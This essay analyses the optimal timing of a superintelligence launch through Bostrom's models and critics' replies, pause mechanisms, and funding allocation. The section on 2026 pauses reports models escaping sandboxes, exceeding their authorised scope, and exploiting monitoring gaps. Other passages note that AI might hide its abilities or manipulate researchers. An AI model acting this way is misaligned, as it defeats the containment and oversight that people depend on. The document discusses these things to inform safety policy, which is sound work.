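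Häggström also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without informed consent. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a failed operation kills only a patient who agreed to it, while a failed launch would also kill people who wanted to wait. No change to the formula can fix this, because the objection is about who may take the risk, not how large it is.

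### Who gains and who bears the risk

In the model, everyone who survives a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years of life. One commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got the treatment. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost any risk would be too high.

The formula can show how much access matters. Suppose a successful launch gives a share of people 1,400 more years and leaves the rest with the 40 they can expect now.

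| Share of people who get the longer life | Best wait in the running example |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 months |
| Half | 11 months |
| One in ten | 2.8 years |
| One in a hundred | 13 years |

Unequal access therefore changes the date very little unless the treatment reaches only a small minority. This is partly because the model only adds up years, so it ranks giving 1,400 years to one person in ten above giving everyone an extra century. Many people would find that unjust.

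Another reader used the same feature to argue against the basic model. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk could also represent the share of people who die at launch. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but for anyone who cares at all about future generations it is better than the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

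Bostrom answered that selecting people to kill may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to proceed, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The certain deal would also leave some people with far more life than others, while in the gamble everyone has the same fate. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but a sum of life-years can't capture them, so they count against using such sums alone to choose a date.

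A forum user called cousin_it pointed to outcomes worse than death, such as powerful people aligning AI to themselves and keeping everyone else in permanent servitude. The model treats every failure as death, with a value of zero. If one failure in ten instead brought 1,400 years that were as bad as success would be good, the best wait in the running example would rise from eight months to about a year and a half. If every failure did, the best wait would be about seven years. The model could also err in the other direction because, as Bostrom notes, a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

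Commenters also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best wait in the running example would grow to about six and a half years. Preserving people's brains after death would also be a reason to wait, if someone could later revive them. One reader complained that the paper models better medicine only as a variation and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing had been slow, but gave no number.

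### Whether the paper makes a case for haste

Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as support for going faster and, when challenged, retreat to saying it is only a technically correct calculation. Häggström expects the same and is angrier about it. He calls the statement that the paper covers only existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one about extinction for later, though it may be too late by then. He dreads policymakers reading the paper, and names Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, as someone it might encourage.

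Bostrom conceded that people might misuse the paper this way, and said the same was true of much of his work. He said he had no particular talent for staying on message, and that trying much harder to do so would destroy whatever value his writing had. The paper does say it supports no particular policy, and warns that badly designed attempts to slow AI could backfire. One commenter defended Bostrom by saying that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they don't hold.

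The paper supports an immediate launch only under some assumptions. Häggström notes that it sometimes recommends launching at once even with a 95% risk of catastrophe. That result requires safety research to make no progress and people to have no pure time preference. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait in the same table is more than 15 years. If safety research makes no progress but the discount rate is 3%, the paper recommends never launching.

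### If you are unsure which view is right

Many people find something right in both views. They think the end of humanity would be terrible, but also that a dying patient has a stronger claim on us than someone who may never exist. Different ways of acting on this uncertainty lead to very different dates in the running example. The figures below use Bostrom's 2.5% death rate.

The simplest approach is to act on whichever view seems more likely to be true. Someone 51% confident in the person-affecting view would then launch after eight months, while someone 49% confident would wait 29 years. A two-point difference in confidence seems too small to justify moving the date by 28 years.

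A second method multiplies the value at stake on each view by the chance that the view is right. If we count years of life in the same units on both views, the impersonal view nearly always outweighs the person-affecting view. On the conservative estimate of 10^14 future people, each living for 70 years, there are almost 800 times as many years of life ahead as people now alive could expect from a launch. Even someone only 1% confident in the impersonal view should then wait about 18 years. With 10^27 future people, the wait would be 29 years. Supporters of the person-affecting view can fairly object that a view shouldn't prevail just because more would be at stake if it were right.

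One response is to give the two views equal stakes by scoring each view's worst date between now and year 29 as 0 and its best as 1, then weighting the scores by our confidence in each view. With equal confidence in both, the best wait is about 10 years. With 80% confidence in the person-affecting view, it is just under 4 years, and with 20%, it is nearly 20. This method avoids sudden jumps, but the scores depend on which dates count as options, and there is no obvious reason to stop at year 29.

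In his replies, Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is. He doesn't work out what it would decide about AI. Suppose the two views have equal numbers of delegates, and a coin toss picks one side's favourite date if they can't agree. Both sides would prefer any wait between about 6 and 16 years to the coin toss, so they could agree on many different dates. Each side would give up little that it values, because waiting through the first decade removes most of the transition risk, while people now alive lose less than a tenth of their life expectancy.

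A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reached a similar date by asking how much people would sacrifice for all future generations. If they would give up 10% of their life expectancy, the wait in the running example grows from eight months to 11 years. They could still expect to live about 1,008 years, and humanity's chance of survival would be about 93%. Giving up 1% would allow a wait of more than three years.

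The conflict is also smaller than these figures suggest if the death rate at launch is closer to 1% than 2.5%. People now alive would then benefit most from a wait of eight or nine years, and waiting a decade would hardly be a sacrifice. How hard it is to compromise depends more on the rate of safety progress. If the transition risk halves every year, the best wait is 2.6 years in Bostrom's model and 7 years in the impersonal one. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, immediate launch is best in his model, while a wait of 79 years is best in the impersonal one.

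## Choose how and when to slow down

The calculations so far assume that someone can pick the launch date. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that nobody has full control over it. People want different dates, and a clumsy attempt to reach the best date could lead to a much worse one. The method of delay also has effects beyond the time it adds. A ten-year delay under a treaty that the United States and China both trust would give safety researchers as much time as one enforced by a world police force, but the two could leave very different people in power.

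It also matters when the delay comes, and Bostrom's later models explore how much.

### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom divides the wait into the time before AGI could be deployed and a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. During the pause, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He expects safety research to advance quickly at first, which he calls a "safety windfall", and then to slow as researchers use up the easiest ideas.

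The first three columns of the table show one of his schedules. The other two apply it to the running example, with a 20% risk at the start of the pause and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Transition risk at the end | Chance of survival if launched then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 3.6 months | 70% | 13.9% | 86.0% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% | 89.4% |
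| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 91.3% |
| Slow progress | No limit | 2% | 4.7% after 33 years in all | 92.2% |

His model still counts only people now alive. It assumes a 3% discount rate, a life twice as good after launch, the mild risk aversion described earlier, and safety that improves by 5% a year before AGI. Under these assumptions, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends these pauses for different starting risks.

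| Years until AGI is possible | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few answers keep appearing because they are the points at which Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows. Very fast progress ends after 3.6 months, fast progress after 1.3 years and moderate progress after 6.3 years. Waiting stops being worthwhile soon after progress slows. If the fast progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the recommended pauses would be longer. The model supports a general policy of pausing while safety improves quickly, but it gives no independent reason to think that this period lasts 1.3 years.

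On the impersonal view, the best pause under the same schedule is about 33 years. But about half of the gain in survival comes in the first 3.6 months, and more than three quarters in the first 1.3 years. People who disagree about whose interests count could therefore all support a short late pause, as long as they expect the windfall.

They would disagree more about what to do before AGI. Bostrom also considers speeding up that period. If AGI is due in ten years and today's risk is 20%, the best plan in his model is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which brings the launch forward by almost nine years. He summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It follows from his assumptions that a year with the system removes more risk than a year without it, and that people die at the same rate in both.

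The impersonal view reverses this. The ten years before AGI also make the launch safer and carry little background risk, so keeping all ten raises the best attainable chance of survival from 92.2% to 93.6%. Those years would also give governments time to build protections against a seizure of power, a benefit that neither calculation includes.

### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause doesn't adjust to what people learn during it, so Bostrom adds tests to the model. At the start of the pause, the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its true risk at that moment. After each result, they update their beliefs about the risk and decide again whether to launch.

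Suppose AGI is available today. The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. One result is therefore good evidence of whether the system is terrible, but these tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Tests can make the average wait longer or shorter. If progress slows to 5% a year after the first 16 months, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows only to 10% a year, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests still leave people better off in the second case by the model's standard, because they no longer spend years improving systems that keep passing. The benefit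 of testing is under 4% in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. He attributes this partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and weak, and adds that real tests could also show researchers what to fix.

A rule for responding to evidence is probably the most useful idea in the later models, because it doesn't require anyone to know the rate of safety progress in advance. But it fails if every test misses the same flaw, and it relies on people who will accept bad news. A company that has promised its investors a release date may find reasons to discount a failed test.

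### Where the model is weakest

The compromise between the two moral views over a short pause depends on the windfall being real, and that is the assumption most open to criticism. Bostrom chose the rates of 70% and 25% to make the idea concrete, and nobody has measured them. If safety instead improved by 5% a year throughout, a pause of 1.3 years would raise the chance of survival in the running example by 1.2 percentage points, not 9.4. It would then be best to launch within about a month under Bostrom's model, because people now alive would gain too little from waiting, but to wait 46 years under the impersonal view.

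A dangerous system could do harm even before launch, because researchers can't study it without running it, and it might escape or manipulate them. On Bostrom's schedule, the first 3.6 months of a pause would raise the chance of survival even if keeping the system in the laboratory carried a catastrophe risk of 19% a year. The whole of the following year would be worthwhile only if that risk were below about 3.3% a year, and the five years after that only if it were below about 0.35%. Better containment therefore makes a pause safer and allows it to usefully last longer.

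Other people's AI could also make the wait dangerous. Bostrom thinks systems just short of AGI might spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the chance of a major war. If the death rate doubled during the pause, his recommended wait for a system available today with a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

He also treats launch as a single event, though he acknowledges that deployment may be gradual. A company could use a new model for its own research for months before selling it. By then the model might have helped design its successor, so it would be hard to say when the pause should have started.

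### Three ways to buy time

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm, but he gives no probabilities for them. The danger depends heavily on who imposes the pause.

The simplest kind of slowdown needs only one company. A developer that reaches AGI first could use some of its lead to take precautions before deploying. This requires no new regulator, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a rival catches up. If the case for caution is strong enough, the rival might agree to stop as well.

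The drawback is that leads are short. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and any lead is a few months at most. On his schedule, a company that used a six-week lead for safety work would cut a 20% risk to about 17%, and one with a seven-month lead, the average American lead over China, would cut it to about 13%. These are large gains for so little time, but they make only the company's own system safer. If a rival then launched a system with a 20% risk, humanity would still face that risk, unless the leader had shared its methods or could use its own AI to protect everyone.

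A **government moratorium** could last for years and would bind every developer in the country. It fails if the work moves abroad. It might also exempt national security, which would shift AI development from companies to the military, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. Bostrom thinks this could make an AI-assisted coup more likely and the safety work less competent. The law might also be badly written, so that researchers spend their time on paperwork that has little to do with the real danger.

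The politics behind a moratorium would affect how easily it could end. Officials who imposed it for technical reasons could lift it when those reasons no longer applied. It would be harder to lift if it came from a mass movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow AGI once the technology met a safety standard. In principle this is better than a ban, since the delay would depend on progress rather than a set date, but Bostrom doubts that anyone could specify the standard precisely enough.

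A moratorium that covers only the training of new models would also let chips and algorithms keep improving. If the largest developer's computing power doubled every year, it would be 32 times greater after a five-year ban. AI might then advance in months through stages that people would otherwise have had years to adapt to. In an extreme case, people could eventually build a dangerous system on ordinary home computers, where no government could stop them.

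An **international prohibition** could close these gaps. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nations should ban advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Including chips and algorithms in the ban would stop unused capability from building up, but would require monitoring far more people and places. Bostrom reports that their proposed treaty has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to build it safely.

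Such a ban could delay advanced AI by decades, but every country able to build it would have to comply. If a few refused, development would continue in the least cooperative states. Countries that signed might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating. Stricter enforcement would reduce these dangers, but a body powerful enough to inspect every large data centre could itself grow into a global dictatorship.

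A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge could decide to wait a little longer, and under a worldwide ban nobody else could go ahead without them. An older post, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, puts the chance of a permanent ban between 1% and 10%, partly because getting everyone to stop looks hard. The chance would be higher once a ban was in force.

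In the running example, a ten-year ban raises the chance of survival from 80% to 92%. If a permanent ban would lead humanity to eventually die out from other causes, the ten-year ban is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below 13%. If growth without transformative AI would give humanity the 65% chance of lasting survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the limit rises to about 45%. Someone who expects other dangers to fade can therefore accept a much greater risk of a permanent ban.

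Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement for when American and Chinese projects are level and neither dares to stop alone. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI centres were idle. This pause could provide the months in which he expects safety to improve fastest, with much simpler arrangements than a permanent treaty would need.

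Governments also slow AI without meaning to. Export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would all delay AI slightly. Bostrom thinks anyone judging such policies should know whether the delay is desirable.

### The case for stopping now

Someone who wants a long halt may start from a higher estimate of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. If the risk today is 99%, the best choice in Bostrom's model, on the schedule in the first table, is to pause for 6.3 years and then launch, even though the risk is still about 40%. On the impersonal view, with the same schedule and the background risk in the running example, the best pause would be about 112 years. Given their estimate of the risk, Yudkowsky and Soares don't need unusual reasoning to demand a very long delay.

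They also have reason to doubt that a late pause would happen. Companies will have the most to gain from using AGI, and the most to fear from a rival that uses it, just when it becomes possible. Treaties usually take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for clear proof of AGI before starting talks may have no agreement ready when they need it.

People might not notice that the moment had come. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on a podcast that everyone in Washington would know if a company had the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a data centre. Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its abilities as well as its aims. He cites growing evidence, some of it from Anthropic, that present systems are beginning to show the situational awareness this would require. If he is right, a plan to pause when such a system arrives depends partly on the system not hiding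 what it can do.

Bostrom worries about the opposite mistake, pausing too early. If nothing seems to come of the pause, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Those who warned of disaster could also lose credibility if governments ignored them and no disaster followed.

Suppose campaigners can win either an early halt or a late pause, but not both. In the running example, an early halt of two years, with safety improving by 10% a year, would raise the chance of survival by 3.6 percentage points. The late pause of 1.3 years would raise it by 9.4 points if the windfall is real. In that case, holding out for the late pause is better only if it has at least a 39% chance of happening. Without the windfall, the early halt is better even if the late pause is certain. The choice therefore depends on whether the research windfall is real, which nobody knows, and on how likely the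 late pause is politically, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, an August article by Axios, says the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for deployment. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

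The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During those 11 days, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, describes a move to offline environments for training and evaluation.

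This resembles Bostrom's windfall on a small scale, since a company stopped, used its strongest models to look for dangers in its own systems and fixed several within days. But containment is unusually easy to test, because an agent either reaches the internet or doesn't. Progress on testing whether a model has good aims could be much slower, and those aims would matter most after a launch.

Outsiders also have limited means of checking the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this as of 22 October.

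OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's September report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

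These pauses make the first of Bostrom's three means look more feasible than a sceptic might have expected. Companies in a close race stopped valuable work without a law or a treaty, and at least one gave up a planned release. But they were responding to specific failures and stopped only for days or weeks. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and a pause of 1.3 years would be about 43 times as long. Even at Bostrom's fastest rate of progress, an 11-day pause would cut a 20% risk only to 19.3%.

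We can't tell from these events whether the pauses made a catastrophe less likely. Nobody can observe the same year without them, and closing a route to the internet doesn't measure transition risk. A calm few months afterwards would also be weak evidence, because a one-off risk of 20% at some future launch can't be distinguished from one of 18% until the launch.

Longer pauses would probably need rivals to stop together, and so far they have agreed to less. Amodei has called for an extra year or two, close to the most common optimal pause in Bostrom's model. His September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's September report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario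 Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Having evaluators doesn't itself slow development, but they could give each company evidence about whether its rivals were being careful, which a joint slowdown would need.

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September also deals with oversight. The Associated Press's September report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could cite the auditor's findings to justify stopping development, but would face no legal penalty under the accord if it continued.

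Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Talks like these could prepare for the limited suspension that Bostrom describes. The two governments would first have to agree on which training runs to stop, for how long, and whose inspectors could enter the data centres.

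## Divide effort between the date and the outcome

Few funders or researchers can arrange a treaty or stop a company's training run. Most choose among smaller projects that might delay AI by a few weeks or make it slightly safer whenever it arrives. Comparing these projects requires a common unit, and the simplest is the change in humanity's chance of survival.

### An exchange rate between delay and safety

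At the start of the running example, safety work reduces transition risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, and background risk offsets 0.08 points of that gain. Each week of delay therefore gives a net gain of about 0.04 points. A project that directly cuts transition risk by 0.1 points, from 20% to 19.9%, is worth about two and a half weeks of delay.

This exchange rate depends heavily on the assumed rate of safety progress.

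| Yearly fall in transition risk | Gain in survival from one week of delay now | Delay worth as much as a direct cut of 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 points | 3 days |
| 20% | 0.084 points | 8 days |
| 10% | 0.039 points | 2.6 weeks |
| 5% | 0.018 points | 5.5 weeks |
| 1% | 0.002 points | 10 months |
| None | −0.002 points | No delay is worth anything |

Delaying transformative AI does more good when safety research is going well, so funding good research also makes other people's efforts to delay it more valuable.

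The rate also depends on when the extra week comes. If AI is ten years away, one more week at the end adds only about 0.012 points, because researchers will already have removed most of the risk. In that case, a project that fixes a flaw nobody else would have fixed is worth about eight weeks of delay. But if later researchers would have reduced that flaw along with all the others, the project keeps only about a third of its benefit and is worth about three weeks. A week at the start of a late pause could be worth nearly 12 times as much as a week now, if Bostrom's safety windfall is real.

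All of these figures are based on the impersonal view. In Bostrom's model for people now alive, the same 0.1-point project does as much good as about 29 weeks of delay, because deaths during the wait cancel most of the benefit of waiting. With a death rate of 1% a year instead of his 2.5%, the project does only as much good as a delay of less than four weeks.

Work on the quality of the future can be measured on the same scale, because the expected value of the future is the chance of survival multiplied by how good the future is if we survive. If the chance of survival is 80%, making every surviving future 1% better is worth as much as raising that chance by 0.8 percentage points, or almost five months of delay. With the earlier numbers for control, raising the chance of broadly shared control by one percentage point is worth about five and a half months of delay.

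### Cost, chance of success and other people's work

Suppose a $10 million campaign has a 5% chance of delaying transformative AI by three months, and a $2 million research project has a 10% chance of cutting the transition risk by 0.1 percentage points. If safety improves by 10% a year, the campaign's expected gain is 0.025 points and the research project's is 0.01, so the research does about twice as much good per dollar. If safety improved by 20% a year, the campaign would do slightly more good per dollar. Campaigns can also backfire, and a 1% chance of bringing AI forward by three months would cancel a fifth of this campaign's expected gain.

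A project's value also depends on what would happen without it. If another team would have fixed the same flaw a year later, fixing it now matters only if launch comes during that year.

The value of adding one person also depends on how many already do similar work. If each doubling of effort adds about the same benefit, one more person in a field of 100 does about ten times as much good as one more in a field of 1,000. One reader, commenting on Ord's essay *Broad timelines*, argues that too much work goes into solving alignment and too little into gaining time, but gives no figures and accepts that delay may be harder to achieve. If few people work on delay because they expect to fail, one more person would do less good there than the field's small size suggests.

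### Why the date matters to people who cannot change it

A researcher who cannot affect when transformative AI arrives still has to decide whether to start a PhD, and that depends on whether she would finish early enough to use it. Forecasts of the arrival date therefore matter even to someone who cares only about the outcome.

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives reasons for working early and for working late. The main reason to work late is that distant problems are hard to foresee. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe, then learn that the danger lay in another kind, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thinks that specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

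Other work is more valuable early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains most from correcting course soon. Training is useful for more years if it comes at the start of a career. Recruitment can compound, and Ord suggests that an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before. Ord is least sure about this reason, because he doesn't know how many years ahead such work needs to begin.

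In 2014 he recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leaving most specialised research for later. The experts he cited gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. The decade he had in mind is now over. By his reasoning, someone who expects transformative AI in a few years should already have moved to direct work. But someone who expects it around 2050 is still almost as far from it as he thought he was in 2014.

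In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He had nearly decided against writing another book because AI might arrive first. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years, about the time a book takes to have an effect, at one in five, so the book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A long project with a large enough benefit can therefore still be the best choice. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for an early arrival.

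### Whether early arrival deserves extra weight

If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on making it safe, so each person's contribution may count for more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, expresses this as a formula and compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that.

His main assumption concerns problems of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether a problem needs ten years of one researcher's time or ten thousand, each doubling of the total work has roughly the same chance of solving it. The benefit of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of work aimed at early arrival, relative to work aimed at late arrival, is

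The priority of preparing for early arrival of transformative AI, relative to late arrival, is the product of three ratios: the chance of early arrival divided by the chance of late arrival, the relevance of present work if AI arrives early divided by its relevance if AI arrives late, and the total work done if AI arrives late divided by the total done if it arrives early.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each term from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The last row of the table belongs to a second model.

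| Term | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival, relative to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work to early arrival, relative to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work if AI comes late, relative to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done for late arrival, relative to early | 3 | 1–10 |

The first three medians multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as work aimed at late arrival, even though early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely.

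The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to a field today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. The time remaining therefore does not matter, and the model favors whichever field is smaller now. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, which makes work aimed at late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thinks the truth is somewhere between the two models. He takes them as weak support for more work on early arrival and stronger support for not neglecting either case.

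The estimates came from only five to eight people. The ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.1, using the lowest figure for every term, to about 150, using the highest. So the argument shows why an unlikely early date might deserve extra weight, but not how much.

A post on the blog Multiplier shows how this extra weight can change a career choice. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree that makes them 40% more effective in each year until the end of 2036. Citing AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the post says the importance of future decisions about AI might be distributed as follows: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. Starting the job immediately covers 60% of the total importance. Taking the degree first covers 45%, which the extra effectiveness raises to the equivalent of 63%, so the degree is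 slightly better.

The author then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of the years after 2036 to a third. This is partly because fewer people will be working on an early arrival, and partly because we already know which companies, techniques and political leaders would probably be involved. The four shares become 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and starting work now beats the degree by 87 to about 60. The author took these multipliers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be totally wrong. But the degree loses even if work before 2029 has only 1.2 times the usual influence.

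### The case for later dates

Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but argues that this doesn't settle where effort does the most good. Preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it protects is better, and Forethought's two researchers rated a future without takeover higher if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. By their estimates, someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should work on the 2027 scenario instead only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought's comparison doesn't include the probability of each date, so anyone using it has to multiply by that probability separately.

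Resources can also grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its people and money would multiply by between two and six from 2027 to 2035. Governments and other donors would probably spend more too, so each extra dollar might do less.

Forethought's advice depends on what someone has to offer. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most influence if AI comes soon. Funders may do better to focus on AI arriving closer to 2035, because new organisations can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. A slower transition might also give funders time to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers that are under human control.

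For work on improving the quality of a surviving future, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on scenarios where transformative AI arrives more than ten years from now. Survival seems more likely in those scenarios, so improvements in quality are more likely to matter. One reason to focus on earlier dates instead is that people who worry about AI safety have unusually close ties to today's leading companies, and might lose that influence if a government or a Chinese developer took the lead.

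A commenter on *Broad timelines* gives a good practical reason to plan for early arrival. Work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if AI comes late, while plans that need 15 years are little use if it comes in three. A method of testing AI systems is more likely to stay useful than a campaign built around the current American government.

### Splitting a budget

Suppose a foundation has $20 million to spend on safety. It defines "early" as within five years and uses Ord's estimate of a 20% chance that AI comes early. Others will spend $30 million on work that helps only if AI comes early and $150 million on work that helps only if it comes late. Returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and the stakes are equal in both cases.

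The foundation does best if each case's share of total spending matches its probability. Total spending, including the foundation's own money, is $200 million, so early arrival, which is 20% likely, should get $40 million. Others supply $30 million of that, and the foundation adds the remaining $10 million, which is half its budget.

This answer depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of early arrival is 15%, the foundation should spend the whole $20 million on work suited to late arrival, and if it is 25%, it should spend it all on work suited to early arrival. A small foundation mostly fills gaps that others leave, so a small change in what the whole field should do can reverse what the foundation should do.

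Mistakes matter much less than these swings suggest. At a 20% chance, the even split achieves only about 9% more than spending everything on late arrival, and 7% more than spending everything on early arrival. The foundation could easily gain more by choosing better projects within each case.

The calculation can also include Forethought's argument. If a future in which humanity survives is worth 30% more when AI comes late, the early share falls from $10 million to about $2.3 million. If it is worth 50% more, the early share falls to zero.

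### Whether to spend now at all

The foundation could also invest its money and let a later generation spend it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) argues that people who care impartially about the long-term future should generally do this. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Spending now is better only if the present is unusually influential, by which he means that a given amount of money or work, used directly, can do an unusually large amount of expected good.

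MacAskill thinks we should start out very sceptical that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. For a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance, that ratio is about three. He doubts that informal arguments about AI could be so much stronger.

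His other argument is that knowledge has made each generation better at doing good. An educated European in 1600 believed in witches and saw slavery as natural, so he would have done more good by leaving his money to us. Our descendants may find our priorities similarly mistaken.

MacAskill also gives reasons on the other side. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a small group can affect everyone. Economic growth is also unusually fast. If it continued at 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, so it can't last. Such rapid invention makes this period more likely to produce a technology that decides the future, though MacAskill notes that the decisive century could still come later.

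In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects both of MacAskill's main arguments. He objects that MacAskill redefines the claim earlier writers had in mind in the first, and that the definition of influence is too ambiguous to support the second. For a funder, it matters more that nobody can give money to the past or reliably send it a million years ahead. MacAskill accepts that the useful comparison is with people who could receive the money, perhaps over the next thousand years.

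An early date for transformative AI greatly weakens the case for investing money to spend later. Money invested at 5% a year would grow by about 80% by 2038, but that is Ord's median date for transformative AI, so there is an even chance that AI would arrive first. If money were useless after that, the expected value of the investment would be about 90% of the sum invested. Waiting would then be better than spending now only if people learned enough by 2038 to make each dollar at least 11% more effective. That is quite possible, but some of the learning has to come from research funded now. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably be spending more now.

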